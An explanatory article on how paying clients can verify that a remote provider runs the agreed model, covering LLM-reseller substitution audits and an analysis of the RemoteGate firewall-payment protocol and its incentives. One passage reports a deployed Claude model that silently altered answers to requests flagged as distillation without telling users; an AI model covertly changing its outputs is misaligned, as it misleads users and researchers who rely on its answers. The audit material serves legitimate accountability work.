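# Deployment verification: how a paying client can check that a remote provider keeps the agreed model running

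## What the client wants to know and what it may not ask

Deployment verification means checking from outside that a provider's computers are running the machine-learning model a client has paid for. Suppose an insurance company pays a flat monthly fee for a named language model to summarise claims letters. The company sends each letter over the internet and receives a summary, but nobody there ever sees the machine, the software or the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that make it up. The summaries look fine, but they would probably also look fine if a much cheaper model had written all of them, or one in twenty.

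The insurance company is the client, and the firm that runs the machines is the provider. The agreed model is whatever the provider is paid to keep in use, such as a language model, an image classifier, or a firewall rule that drops hostile traffic. The problem got its name from the firewall case. In *REMOTEGATE*, Aggarwal, Zamani and Christodorescu (2017) asked how a website under attack could pay a distant firewall to keep an attack filter in place. Sometimes the provider is a middleman. In *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services*, Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019) add a third firm, the supplier, behind the provider, and the client has to work out whether the provider ever contacts the supplier.

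The "agreed model" has to include the agreed settings, because the model's name alone may not specify what the client bought. Many current language models have a setting for reasoning effort, meaning how much working-out the model does before it answers, and more effort costs more. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, point out that a reseller can pass a request to the right model with the effort turned down. A test of the model's identity would not detect this. Economists call such a purchase a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it.

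### Installed, still running, applied to this client

The client wants to know whether the provider installed the agreed model, whether that model is still running some weeks into the contract, and whether it handles all of the client's requests.

A test on the first day shows little beyond whether the provider installed the agreed model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such a result can become outdated. The researchers bought access to two well-known models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 resellers, and compared the answers to factual questions with those obtained directly from the models' makers. Seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten others gave noticeably worse answers for at least one model. The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairings of reseller and model. Nine pairings failed both times,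 19 passed both times, five went from failing to passing, and two went from passing to failing. One reseller charging the official price had at first matched the official accuracy on GPT-6 Astra, but in the second test it fell about 25 percentage points short. Some of its answers claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. This suggests that some of the traffic went to an older model, although Wu and colleagues stop short of saying so. Changed instructions, refusal rules or stored answers can also lower accuracy, and some of the smaller reversals may be noise.

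Coverage is a separate question, because a provider can run the agreed model around the clock and still answer a particular client with something else. This happened by accident in August 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers got worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. These percentages don't show how unevenly users were affected. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had taken a request, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

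The substitution rate, written ρ (rho), is the share of requests answered by something other than the agreed model. Full substitution is ρ = 1. A provider that wants to avoid being caught will prefer a small ρ, even though it saves less money. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes such substitution as "invisible in any single response".

### Careless, profit-seeking and malicious providers

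Anthropic's routing error is a case of carelessness. The company writes that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that its own evaluations failed to detect the problems users reported. A careless provider does not try to evade tests and will usually thank a client who finds a fault. But the client can't rely on the provider's assurances, because the provider may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong.

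A profit-seeking provider substitutes a cheaper model when the saving exceeds the expected penalty. The saving can be large. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a provider that sells a model with 405 billion weights but runs its sibling with 70 billion, or runs a quantized version, in which each weight takes up fewer bits. They also mention a milder motive, rerouting requests when the right model is overloaded. Zhang and colleagues observe that revenue under a flat monthly fee does not depend on usage, so any computing the provider skips adds to its profit. Under billing by the token (a word or piece of a word), a reseller may instead turn the effort up to sell more tokens. Written service agreements have not always helped. Canim and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's agreement for its machine-learning service covered uptime but not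 accuracy, so a weaker model could meet it by staying available.

A provider saves the most money by running no model at all. A language-model provider can hardly try this, because the client would notice the missing answers. The provider of an attack filter could, because on a day without attacks the client can't tell whether the filter is switched on.

Finally, a provider may want something other than the fee. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, consider providers who maliciously retrain a model to change its behaviour and serve it under the old name. Withholding payment may not deter such a provider, because its gain comes from outside the contract. The client therefore needs a check that works whatever the provider's motive, which is a much stronger requirement than making honesty more profitable than cheating.

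### Honest reasons for secrecy

Inspecting the provider's system would be the most obvious way to check the model, but honest and dishonest providers share the same reasonable grounds for refusing.

Trade secrets are the first limit on what a client may ask. The weights of a leading model are most of what its maker has to sell. Even the model's answers can give some of this away, and Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract its models' reasoning. The second limit is security. Aggarwal and colleagues never have the client ask for the firewall's rules, because an attacker who can study the rules can look for a way around them. The third is other customers' privacy. An outside client can expect to see less than Anthropic's own engineers did in the 2025 incident, when privacy controls limited which conversations they could read and slowed their search for the bugs.

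Verification can conflict with the provider's secrecy. A verification signal is anything the client observes that is more likely when the agreed model is running than when it is not, and a detailed signal also tends to reveal something about the provider's internals. Cai and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed a model's full output probabilities using an interface feature that let users adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. Several major providers then removed or restricted the feature, although an auditor could have used the reconstructed probabilities to recognise the model.

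Sometimes a provider substitutes a model for protective reasons. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for hidden safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model. When the system flagged a request as possible distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers, it altered its answers without telling the user. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations. Anthropic then began sending flagged requests to a different model and letting the user see the switch, though a visible safeguard may be easier to probe for people who want to get around it. Anthropic's apps now show a notice and label the response with the model that answered, and developers can arrange the retry themselves, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. A switch the client knows about is not a breach, so the client needs to detect only undisclosed switches.

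### How to judge a check

The detection probability, q, is the chance that a check flags a provider who is not running the agreed model. The false-alarm rate, α (alpha), is the chance that it flags an honest one. The two should be reported together, because either is easy to perfect alone by flagging everybody or nobody. q is also hard to interpret without knowing which model was substituted and how often. The audit in *API-TAIL* sends 200 requests. When a closely related model answered 10% of them, the audit detected the substitution 33% of the time in its hardest main setting and almost always in its easiest.

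False alarms arise because honest providers configure their models differently. They choose different temperatures (how much randomness goes into picking each word), add standing instructions, or penalise repetition, mostly without documenting it, and each choice shifts the answers. *API-TAIL* reports a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% across 26 services presumed honest. A client who wants to know whether the model is still running has to repeat the check, which makes a false alarm more likely. With twelve independent monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the client has a 46% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider at least once in the year.

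Leakage is what the client learns about the provider's internals from the signals. Cost includes the client's test requests, any slowdown on the provider's side, and often the expense of a reference copy, which is a copy of the agreed model that the client or an auditor can run for comparison. The *API-TAIL* audit costs under 16 US cents in fees plus a few minutes on a graphics processor, but it requires the model's weights, so it can't check a model whose maker keeps them secret.

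The remaining measure is whom the client must trust. Some checks replace trust in the provider with trust in someone else, which helps little if the client doesn't trust that party either. If special hardware certifies which program it is running, the client must trust the chip's manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues say of their own preferred solution. Disputes over payment may call for an arbiter, a third party that settles them. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists a "trusted arbitrator" among the standard roles in the governance of machine learning.

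### How many answers to check

Suppose the client can judge each answer perfectly: shown one answer, it knows whether the agreed model wrote it. If a share ρ of answers is wrong, a randomly chosen answer is fine with probability 1 − ρ, and n independently chosen answers are all fine with probability (1 − ρ)^n. The client therefore catches at least one wrong answer with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^n.

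For ρ = 0.05, 59 checks give about a 95% chance of detection. The formula does not depend on total traffic, so 59 checks are as effective for a client with a million requests as for one with ten thousand.

A client can rarely be certain which model produced an answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses "tells", answers so untypical of the agreed model that they point to another. If only a share t of the substitute's answers are tells, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − ρt)^n, and when t is one half the client needs 119 checks instead of 59. The agreed model will also produce occasional tells. If 1% of its answers are tells, a client who raises the alarm at the first one will wrongly accuse an honest provider in about 45% of 59-answer audits. Raising the alarm at the first tell works only if the agreed model produces tells at a rate much lower than ρ.

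In the worst case, no single answer reveals the substitution and only the distribution of answers shifts. If the client scores each answer, for example by its length or how predictable its wording is, and the substitute's scores are higher by d on average, then a substitution rate of ρ raises the overall average by only ρd. Chance variation in an average of n scores shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of answers needed to detect the shift grows as 1/ρ², which means that halving the substitution rate quadruples the number needed.

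The table compares the two extremes. The right-hand column is for the case where d equals one standard deviation of the scores and each kind of error has a 5% chance.

| Substitution rate ρ | Checks if each answer can be judged perfectly | Checks if only the average shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | about 270 |
| 10% | 29 | about 1,080 |
| 5% | 59 | about 4,330 |
| 1% | 299 | about 108,000 |

Which column applies depends on the pair of models. In tests by the same three authors on commercial models that were reasonably easy to tell apart, it took roughly 8, 16, 32 and 64 queries to distinguish honest service from substitution rates of 40, 20, 10 and 5%. That is close to the law that requires fewer queries. Distinguishing a single model running at two different temperatures followed the law that requires more.

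All these figures assume that the checks are a fair sample of what the client ordinarily receives. A provider that recognises test questions can send them to the agreed model and everything else to the substitute, so the client will find no substitution however many answers it checks. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their test to avoid query patterns that a provider could detect. The sample can also be unrepresentative by accident. If routing is sticky, meaning that requests in the same session tend to go to the same server, 59 questions in one session may amount to little more than a single check, so the client has to spread them over separate sessions and days.

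## RemoteGate: paying a remote firewall to keep an attack filter

Aggarwal and colleagues at Visa Research designed RemoteGate in 2017 as a way to pay for a remote attack filter. The filter drops packets, the small units of data that computers exchange over the internet. Dropped packets never reach the client, so it can't examine a sample of them as it could with purchased answers, but RemoteGate still lets it pay for the filter.

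In a denial-of-service attack, a flood of pointless requests keeps a website's server too busy to answer real visitors. The server could try to filter out the bad packets itself, but it may be better to do this at the gateway, the device that connects the attacker's local network to the internet. Gateways usually handle less traffic than a busy server and can classify it more easily, according to *Remote configuration of security gateways* (Aggarwal, Zamani and Christodorescu, 2021), the US patent that grew out of the RemoteGate paper. But the gateway belongs to somebody else. Most firewalls protect the local network from the internet and do little to protect the internet from the local network, so the gateway's owner has no particular reason to help. RemoteGate gives the owner a reason by having the server pay, which makes the server the client and the gateway the provider.

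A filter close to the attacker can protect every victim at once. RemoteGate gives the example of thousands of computers under attack from somewhere behind Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. One or two filters near the source would cost far less than upgrading thousands of firewalls. If similar attack packets come from many different places, though, a rule in the client's own firewall would probably be cheaper, according to the paper.

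RemoteGate is designed for a provider that seeks profit but is not malicious. It assumes that both provider and client will cheat if it is profitable, but that neither is working with the attacker. The RemoteGate paper defends this last assumption by comparing the provider to the police: nobody would call them in an emergency if they assumed the officers were in league with the criminal. The paper also admits that the scheme creates a new incentive to collude, since an attacker and a provider could stage an attack and share the client's money.

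### Examples instead of rules

The provider keeps the firewall's rules private, and the client doesn't need to see them. The client sends packets labelled "attack" or "good", and the provider uses them to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The provider may use any learning method. The client then sends unlabelled packets, and the provider returns its classifications. The client learns nothing else about the filter or the rest of the firewall.

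The client must first know which packets are attacks. RemoteGate suggests that it could judge by how frequently packets arrive, or have a person help. The client also needs good packets that are typical of its ordinary traffic, and RemoteGate leaves open how to choose them. The provider accepts only requests to block traffic addressed to the client itself. Otherwise a client could pose as a victim and use the scheme to cut somebody off from Google.

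Correct classifications show that the provider has a working filter somewhere, but not that it is in the firewall. Aggarwal and colleagues write that even after paying for the training, the client "must ensure that the gateway deployed the correct model as promised". This step, deployment verification, comes near the end of the protocol, and the earlier steps determine what the client can check.

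### Finding the right gateway

The client first looks for gateways on the route to the attacker, using a method similar to traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines a packet passes through. It sends probes towards the attack's apparent source, each allowed to travel one step further than the last, and queries every gateway it reaches for the internet addresses behind it. It keeps the gateways that report the attacker's address and starts with the farthest, judging distance by reply delay. This works if traffic takes the same stable route in both directions. The RemoteGate paper leaves other routes for future work.

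The resulting list may be wrong. Attackers can put a false source address on their packets (spoofing), and a gateway might claim addresses it doesn't control to earn money. The client therefore runs a spoof check. It sends the gateway one of the attack packets and Δ, the average time between attack packets. If the gateway recognises the packet as coming from its own network, it confirms this immediately. If not, it generates a secret string, called a stamp, sends it to the client, and attaches it to everything it forwards to the client for 5Δ. If an attack packet arrives with the stamp, the client sends the packet back, and the gateway confirms that the attack passes through it.

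If attack packets arrive at random moments, the chance that none arrives within 5Δ is less than 1%, so the waiting time seems reasonable. The attacker must not learn the stamp, so the patent has the gateway encrypt it. But the check doesn't prevent a gateway operator who only wants the business from skipping the stamping and sending an immediate confirmation.

The pseudocode also contradicts the explanation beside it. In the explanation, a client that receives no stamped attack packet in time concludes that the attack comes from elsewhere and removes the gateway from its list. In the pseudocode, the client accepts the gateway as genuine if no attack packet arrives during the wait. The difference matters because the client repeats the check during the service period, when the result determines whether the provider gets its fee.

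### Agreeing on a price

In RemoteGate, the client pays the provider a reward for learning the filter, then a fee in installments for keeping it in place. The parties agree on the terms of both payments before the learning begins.

The client first decides the most it would pay per correctly classified test packet in the first round. It sends the provider a commitment to this limit, which hides the figure from the provider but prevents the client from changing it later. The client also commits to ε (epsilon), the share of errors it will tolerate. The provider replies with its asking rate, the length of service it can offer, the fee per installment and the number of installments. If the asking rate is no higher than the client's limit, it becomes the agreed rate, and the client reveals the limit so that the provider can check the calculation. For example, with a limit of $1.50 and an asking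 rate of $1, the agreed rate is $1. If the asking rate is above the limit, the client turns to the next gateway on the list.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as a trade in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other party does. This seems doubtful for the provider. A provider that would accept 50 cents still gains by asking for a dollar if the client's limit is above a dollar. The sealed envelope makes asking for more risky, but honest bidding still isn't the best choice in every case.

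The service fee has no formula. The client accepts or rejects the provider's terms, and the authors expect that when a client rejects the number of installments, it will usually be because the number is too low. In the patent, the parties can exchange counterproposals. In the paper, a person helps set the valuations on both sides.

### Learning rounds and the reward

Each learning round begins with fresh labelled packets, which the provider uses to train or retrain its filter. The client then sends test packets, and it can toss a coin to decide whether each one is an attack packet or a good one, so that the provider can't learn anything from the mixture. If the share of errors is at most ε, the client accepts the filter and pays. Otherwise it reveals the correct labels of the test packets, which become extra training material, and starts another round. The client sets a secret maximum number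 of rounds, and a provider that fails to reach the required accuracy by then gets nothing.

Paying for every correct answer would create an obvious problem. A provider that had already learned the filter could give wrong answers on purpose, fail the test, and go on collecting money in further rounds. The reward rule removes this temptation by reducing the rate from round to round. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the numbers of correct answers in each round, let Sᵣ be the total number of correct answers up to round r, and let pᵣ be the rate per correct answer. If the client accepts the filter in round r, it pays

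Rᵣ = pᵣ × Sᵣ.

From the second round onwards, the rate is

pᵣ = pᵣ₋₁ × Sᵣ₋₁ / (2 × Sᵣ).

Suppose the client sends 100 test packets a round, the first-round rate is $1 and ε is 5%. The provider gets 80 packets right in the first round. These would be worth $80, but the client needs at least 95 correct answers, so it doesn't accept the filter and pays nothing yet. In the second round the provider gets 95 right, for a total of 175. The rate drops to 80 / (2 × 175), or about 23 cents, so the client pays $40 for the 175 correct answers. The last row of the table shows the case where the client tolerates an error rate of only 3% and needs a third round.

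| Round | Correct answers | Total so far | Rate per correct answer | Reward if accepted now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | $1.00 | $80 |
| 2 | 95 | 175 | $0.229 | $40 |
| 3 | 97 | 272 | $0.074 | $20 |

The amounts halve exactly, whatever the later scores are. Putting the formula for the rate into the formula for the reward shows why:

Rᵣ = pᵣ × Sᵣ = (pᵣ₋₁ × Sᵣ₋₁) / 2 = Rᵣ₋₁ / 2.

The number of correct answers in the current round cancels out. If the provider had scored 100 in the second round, it would still have received $40. After r rounds the reward is p₁ × a₁ / 2ʳ⁻¹, which depends only on the first score and the number of rounds.

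This is Lemma 1, the paper's only formal result about cheating. Suppose an honest provider would finish in r* rounds, and a dishonest one prolongs the learning by ζ (zeta) rounds. Each extra round halves the reward, so the dishonest provider earns the honest reward divided by 2^ζ, which is less than the honest reward after even one extra round. Giving wrong answers in the first round doesn't help either, because it lowers the reward from which the halving starts. According to the paper, any divisor greater than 1 would work in place of 2.

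In the pseudocode, both parties state the new rate before the provider classifies the round's test packets, but the formula for the rate uses the number of correct answers in that same round. The rule works as intended if the parties calculate the rate after the provider answers.

Halving also reduces the pay of an honest provider whose filter is hard to learn. If the job in the example took five rounds, the reward would fall from $80 to $5. The paper therefore assumes that the client allowed for this reduction when it set its original limit.

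The client has a reason to prolong the learning, because every further round halves its bill. It could do so by marking correct answers as wrong. To discourage this, the protocol has the client reveal the labels of each test set in the following round and open its commitment to ε before it pays. The provider then runs the old test packets through its final filter and withdraws without deploying anything if the client's labels disagree with the filter's by more than ε. False labels would also have produced a bad filter. A client could still choose an unreasonably small ε at the start, but it would then be under attack for longer. RemoteGate assumes that stopping the attack is worth much more to the client than the money it could save.

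### The service period

Once the client is satisfied, it pays the reward through any secure payment system that lets both parties prove afterwards whether the money arrived. Aggarwal and colleagues mention PayPal and Visa's checkout service, among others. The provider is supposed to install the filter after receiving the reward, but it could keep the money and do nothing. The installment fee is meant to make it follow through.

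The agreed service period, Γ (gamma), has ι (iota) installments, so the client divides it into slots of length Γ/ι. A one-day service with 24 installments has one-hour slots. During a slot, the client watches its own incoming traffic and sends the provider no test packets. It already knows that attack packets arrived every Δ on average before the filter. A filter that misses a share ε of them should stretch the average gap to Δ/ε. If an attack packet used to arrive every two seconds and ε is 5%, the average gap should now be at least 40 seconds, so the hourly number should fall from 1,800 to at most 90.

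In each slot the client proceeds as follows:

1. If it receives no attack packets, or the average gap between them is at least Δ/ε, it pays the fee at the end of the slot.
2. If they arrive more often, it traces the route to the attacker again. When the provider is no longer on that route, the attacker has moved, and the client pays the fee because the provider has kept its side of the bargain.
3. If the provider is still on the route, the client repeats the spoof check. When the check suggests that the source address is false, the client again pays the fee.
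4. If the check confirms that the attack packets are coming through the provider, the client writes "BREACH" in its log, stops paying, and turns to a trusted third party to get back the reward and any fees it has already paid.

Under this procedure, the paper's Algorithm 10, the client pays the same fee whether the filter has blocked a million packets or the attack has stopped. If the attack continues from another source, the client still pays this provider and has to find another remedy for that source.

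The provider runs Algorithm 11, which is much shorter. At the end of every slot, the provider checks whether the fee has arrived. If it hasn't, the provider writes "BREACH" in its own log, whatever the client's reason for not paying, and goes to the same third party. Paying in installments limits what either side can lose if the other quits early. If the client notices that the provider has stopped filtering, the provider loses the remaining fees. A client that refuses to pay at the end of a slot has received only one slot of free service.

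The logs record every change in each party's state during the protocol, with the time. The arbiter compares the two logs and decides who broke the agreement, but the paper gives almost no detail on how. In the patent, Aggarwal and colleagues add that the third party can ask for the other party's log, rerun the negotiation and the learning phase to see whether the records make sense, and request a refund of the service fee if the provider didn't deploy the filter. The company that handles the payments could take this role. A rerun might expose a false claim about the price or the test results. It is harder to establish from two contradictory logs whether an attack packet passed through the gateway at a particular time.

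The authors conclude that the provider now has no incentive to leave the filter out, install a different one or remove it early. They argue this in words, without a proof comparable to Lemma 1, and their conclusion depends on the size of the fee and how often a missing filter would go unnoticed.

### Choosing the tolerance and the number of installments

Aggarwal and colleagues advise the client to set ε below Δ/Γ, so that Δ/ε is longer than the whole service period Γ. A working filter would then let through at most about one attack packet in that period, and the client would hardly need to calculate averages.

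This is a demanding standard. With one attack packet every two seconds and a service period of a day, ε has to be below 2/86,400, so the filter may miss only about one attack packet in 43,000. For a flood of 1,000 packets a second, it may miss only about one in 86 million. A test with 100 packets can't establish that accuracy, because a filter that misses one packet in 1,000 would pass it without error about nine times out of ten. The requirement also becomes stricter as the service gets longer. With the 5% used in the examples above and one attack packet every two seconds, the service period could be only 40 seconds under this advice.

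The protocol also uses ε for two different rates. In the learning phase it is the share of errors among all test packets, good and bad, while in the service period it is the share of attack packets that get through. The two are equal only if the filter makes errors equally often on good and bad packets.

More installments put less money at stake in each slot, but each slot must be long enough for the client to complete a spoof check. If the check takes time τ, the slot length Γ/ι must exceed τ, so ι must be less than Γ/τ. Combined with the advice on ε, this limits the number of installments to a multiple of 1/ε. For example, if a spoof check takes 5Δ, ι must be less than 1/(5ε). The one-day service above could have up to 8,640 installments, each covering ten seconds.

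That limit is probably too generous. The client bases it on the first spoof check, which ran while the attack was at full strength, but during the service period the check lasts five times the new average gap between attack packets. If a faulty filter lets one packet through every 30 seconds, the check takes two and a half minutes, far longer than a ten-second slot. A careful client would choose fewer and longer slots.

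### Why the authors did without cryptographic proofs

Aggarwal and colleagues considered several other cryptographic ways to convince the client without exposing the firewall. The closest fit was a zero-knowledge proof, which would have let the provider show that it had learned a suitable filter without revealing anything else about it. The researchers rejected this because the provider would need enough computing power to produce the proof and the client would need software to verify it, and they wanted a client light enough for phones and household devices. The client could also tolerate a few errors, so a score on some test packets seemed good enough in place of mathematical certainty about the filter.

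Another candidate was secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate something together without showing each other their inputs. The client and the provider could have used it to train the filter jointly. The paper rejects it because it could take too long. Such calculations tend to be slow, the filter might be complicated, and a server under attack may soon be unable to communicate with the gateway. The paper also rules out probabilistically checkable proofs, which a client can verify by reading only a few places in a long string of data, because the strings are often enormous.

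These objections concern the resources needed to prove that the provider has learned a good filter. Even if that proof had required none, the client would not have known whether the filter was in the firewall. To check this, RemoteGate would still have needed a way to observe the traffic.

### The patent and the prototype

Visa applied for the patent in August 2018 and received it in July 2021. Its claims cover the payment in installments, the comparison of attack rates before and after deployment, the "BREACH" entries and the appeal to a third party. The patent also allows the client to train the filter and send it to the provider, in which case the client knows exactly what should be running.

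The patent's reward rule differs from the paper's. Each round, the patent multiplies the rate by 1 plus the change in accuracy since the previous round, so the rate rises when accuracy improves. The total reward is this rate times the number of training and test packets sent so far, divided by e (about 2.718). If the client sends 100 packets a round at an initial rate of $1, and accuracy goes from 80% to 95%, the reward grows from about $37 after the first round to about $85 after the second. The paper's rule would have halved the reward. A provider can therefore earn more under the patent's rule by taking longer, and the paper's Lemma 1 no longer applies. The patent's own Lemma 1 only shows that the reward can't exceed the initial rate times the number of rounds times the largest number of packets in any round. To limit the cost, the client can stop when the accuracy is no longer worth the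 reward, using weights it chooses for accuracy and reward.

In the patent, Aggarwal and colleagues also report on a small prototype written in Python and run on a 2015 laptop. It used malicious and harmless web addresses in place of network packets. In each round, the simulated provider trained a simple statistical classifier on 100,000 addresses and was tested on another 10,000. Average accuracy was 99.92% after one round and 99.9994% after two. If an attack packet arrived every two seconds, the one-round accuracy would satisfy the paper's advice on ε for about 40 minutes of service, and the two-round accuracy for almost four days.

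The prototype became much slower under heavier attack. A round took 0.38 seconds on average when attack packets made up 10% of the simulated traffic, but about 4.1 minutes when they made up 62%. The authors suspect that the attack delayed the protocol's own messages. They had already noted in 2017 that a client under a severe flood might be unable to complete the protocol and should then fall back on conventional defences.

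The experiment covered only the learning phase. It didn't test deployment verification, because it had no firewall to install the filter in and no service period. This prototype appears to be the only implementation of RemoteGate, and there is no sign that anyone has used the protocol on a working network.

The authors had hoped to replace the trusted third party with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. It would have negotiated the price, added up the rewards and kept the client's money in escrow. But the contract can't observe the traffic, so it would still need someone to report whether attack packets were coming through the gateway.

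## What RemoteGate's periodic fee does and does not guarantee

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the installment fee leaves the provider with "no incentive to not deploy the model", but they don't work out how large the fee must be. The required fee depends on how likely the client is to notice that the filter is gone. The patent's four lemmas put limits on the learning reward, the number of rounds, the client's opening bid and the number of installments, but none of them shows that the provider keeps the filter in its firewall.

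### How large the fee must be

Neither the paper nor the patent includes the calculation, which is short. Suppose running the filter costs the provider c per slot in computing time, memory and delays for its own users. The client pays f at the end of each slot. If the filter is off, the client notices with probability q, withholds the fee for that slot and ends the contract. The provider values a dollar due one slot later at δ (delta) dollars today. For now, assume that the contract has no end date and that the client never accuses an honest provider.

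An honest provider earns f − c in every slot, so the whole contract is worth V = (f − c)/(1 − δ). If the provider switches the filter off for one slot, it saves c, but with probability q it loses the fee for that slot and the rest of the contract, together worth f + δV. Honesty therefore pays if

q(f + δV) ≥ c.

Substituting V gives the minimum fee:

f ≥ c(1 − δ(1 − q))/q.

With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the minimum fee is 1.45c, or $1.45 an hour for a filter that costs $1 an hour to run. The minimum is the same if the provider considers removing the filter permanently. A fee that only covers the running cost is too low unless the client notices a missing filter every time.

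The labour economics paper *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) derives a very similar formula for an employer that can't watch its workers all the time and can only fire those it catches shirking. Effort costs the worker e, the employer catches shirkers at rate q, the interest rate is r, and workers leave for unrelated reasons at rate b. If a fired worker has nothing to fall back on, the wage must be at least e(1 + (r + b)/q) to deter shirking. For r = 0.05, b = 0 and q = 0.1, this is 1.5e. The small difference from 1.45c comes from the timing of the payments.

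In practice, the client may also accuse an honest provider. If this happens with probability α in each slot, the minimum fee becomes

f ≥ δc + c(1 − δ(1 − α))/(q − α).

For α = 0.05 the result is 2.9c, twice the earlier figure. Running the filter now lowers the chance of an accusation only from 10% to 5%, so the provider gets less protection for its money. The rest of the contract is also worth less, because an honest provider may lose it anyway. In the labour model, b has this second effect, because workers who will have to leave soon "might as well cheat on the firm", as Shapiro and Stiglitz put it.

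The table gives the minimum fee for δ = 0.95. When the false-alarm rate is as high as the detection probability, the provider gains nothing by being honest, so no fee is high enough to keep it honest.

| Detection probability q | No false alarms | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05c | 1.07c | 1.17c |
| 20% | 1.20c | 1.26c | 1.60c |
| 10% | 1.45c | 1.61c | 2.90c |
| 5% | 1.95c | 2.44c | none |
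| 1% | 5.95c | none | none |

The part of the fee above c corresponds to the price premium in Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They studied buyers who can't judge a product before paying for it and can't go to court afterwards. The seller keeps its promise only if the future income it would lose is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating, so buyers who understand this will refuse a price that is too low. The RemoteGate client instead tends to turn away providers whose fee is too high, and in the patent Aggarwal and colleagues suggest it could choose the gateway with the lowest service fee. But a provider that never intends to run the filter has no running costs, so it can underbid every honest competitor.

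The client could recognise a suspiciously low fee only if it knew roughly what the filter costs to run. Klein and Leffler suggest that buyers who don't know a seller's costs can look for spending that the seller could recover only by staying in business, such as advertising or a luxurious shopfront. The owner of a distant gateway may not have spent money in this way.

Klein and Leffler also assume that all customers hear about cheating immediately, whereas RemoteGate's logs are private, so the next client may never find out. If the provider has limited capacity and other clients are waiting, it can replace a lost contract straight away. It then risks only the unpaid installment, so the minimum fee rises to c/q, or 10c in the example.

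### The last installments

The parties agree in advance on the service period and the number of installments, so the provider knows which payment will be the last. Suppose the fee is 2c, well above the minimum of 1.45c, with q = 0.1, δ = 0.95 and no false alarms. Switching off the filter is profitable whenever the provider would lose less than 10c if the client noticed. In the last slot it would lose only the final fee of 2c. One slot earlier it would lose 3.7c, which includes the discounted value of the last slot, and one slot before that 5.2c. The loss is 9.9c with eight slots left and 10.4c with nine, so the provider runs the filter until eight installments remain and then switches it off.

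In a one-day service with hourly installments, the client would have no protection for the last eight hours. It would have a 57% chance of noticing at some point in that time that the filter was gone, but the remaining fees are too small to deter the provider from dropping it. Impatience accounts for only two of those hours, because a provider that values later payments as highly as immediate ones would still drop the filter for the last six installments.

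Klein and Leffler's buyers are in a worse position, because they pay before they discover the quality. In the last period, the seller has nothing to lose by cheating. Buyers who know this won't pay for quality in that period, which leaves the seller with nothing to lose in the period before it, and so on back to the beginning. RemoteGate avoids this complete collapse because the client pays at the end of each slot, so even in the last slot the provider has a fee to lose. But for the fee alone to keep the provider honest until the end, the client would have to pay 10c in every slot.

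A cheaper solution would be to keep the end date uncertain. Klein and Leffler note that a premium can still work if buyers know that the seller will stop trading some day but not when. If the RemoteGate contract had a 1 in 24 chance of ending after each slot, it would still last 24 slots on average, but a fee of about 1.8c would be enough. However, neither party could plan how long the service would last.

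### Refunds and deposits

A client that detects a breach also asks the third party to recover the learning reward and all earlier fees. If a detected breach would make the provider forfeit a sum D, the provider does at least as well by being honest in the last slot when q(f + D) ≥ c. In the example, D must be at least 8c. By the last hour of a one-day service, the provider has collected 23 fees, or 46c, so the third party would need to order a refund of these fees in only about one in six of the breaches the client detects. If the provider believes the threat of a refund, that threat may do more than the fee itself to keep the filter running.

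At the start of the contract, there are no earlier fees to refund. Akerlof and Katz studied this stage for workers who don't put up an explicit bond, a sum they would forfeit for misconduct. In various simplified cases, they found that paying a premium cost the firm less than accepting shirking early on. RemoteGate's learning reward could serve as a bond from the first slot, because the provider receives it before the service begins.

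But the provider already has the money, and in the patent the third party may merely "request" a refund, which the owner of a distant gateway could ignore. It would be safer for a payment company to hold the reward until the service ends, making it a real deposit.

Deposits give the client a reason to report breaches that did not happen. Shapiro and Stiglitz objected to bonds because an employer could keep the money by claiming that a worker had shirked, and outsiders could hardly check the claim. In the one-day example, a client that falsely reported a breach in the last hour could recover 46c. Mistaken reports would also become expensive. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per slot, an honest provider has a 71% chance of facing at least one accusation in 24 slots.

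The client has a good reason not to quarrel with the provider in the first hour, because it wants the attack stopped. That reason is much weaker in the last hour, when the client has little protection left to lose.

Aggarwal and colleagues also mention a non-monetary punishment. After three attacks through the same gateway, for example, the client could block all traffic from it, including visits by ordinary users. An attacker might exploit this to get an honest gateway blocked. They believe their spoof check would prevent this but see much room for improvement.

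### What the client can tell from the attack packets

The calculations so far treat q and α as fixed, but in RemoteGate they depend largely on the attacker. The client judges the filter by the attack packets that reach the client. If the attacker pauses, none arrive whether or not the filter is on, and q falls to zero. A slower attack can have the same effect, because the client compares the current rate with the rate it measured before the contract. With a tolerance ε of 1%, if the attacker slows to 1% of the original rate, a missing filter looks like a working one.

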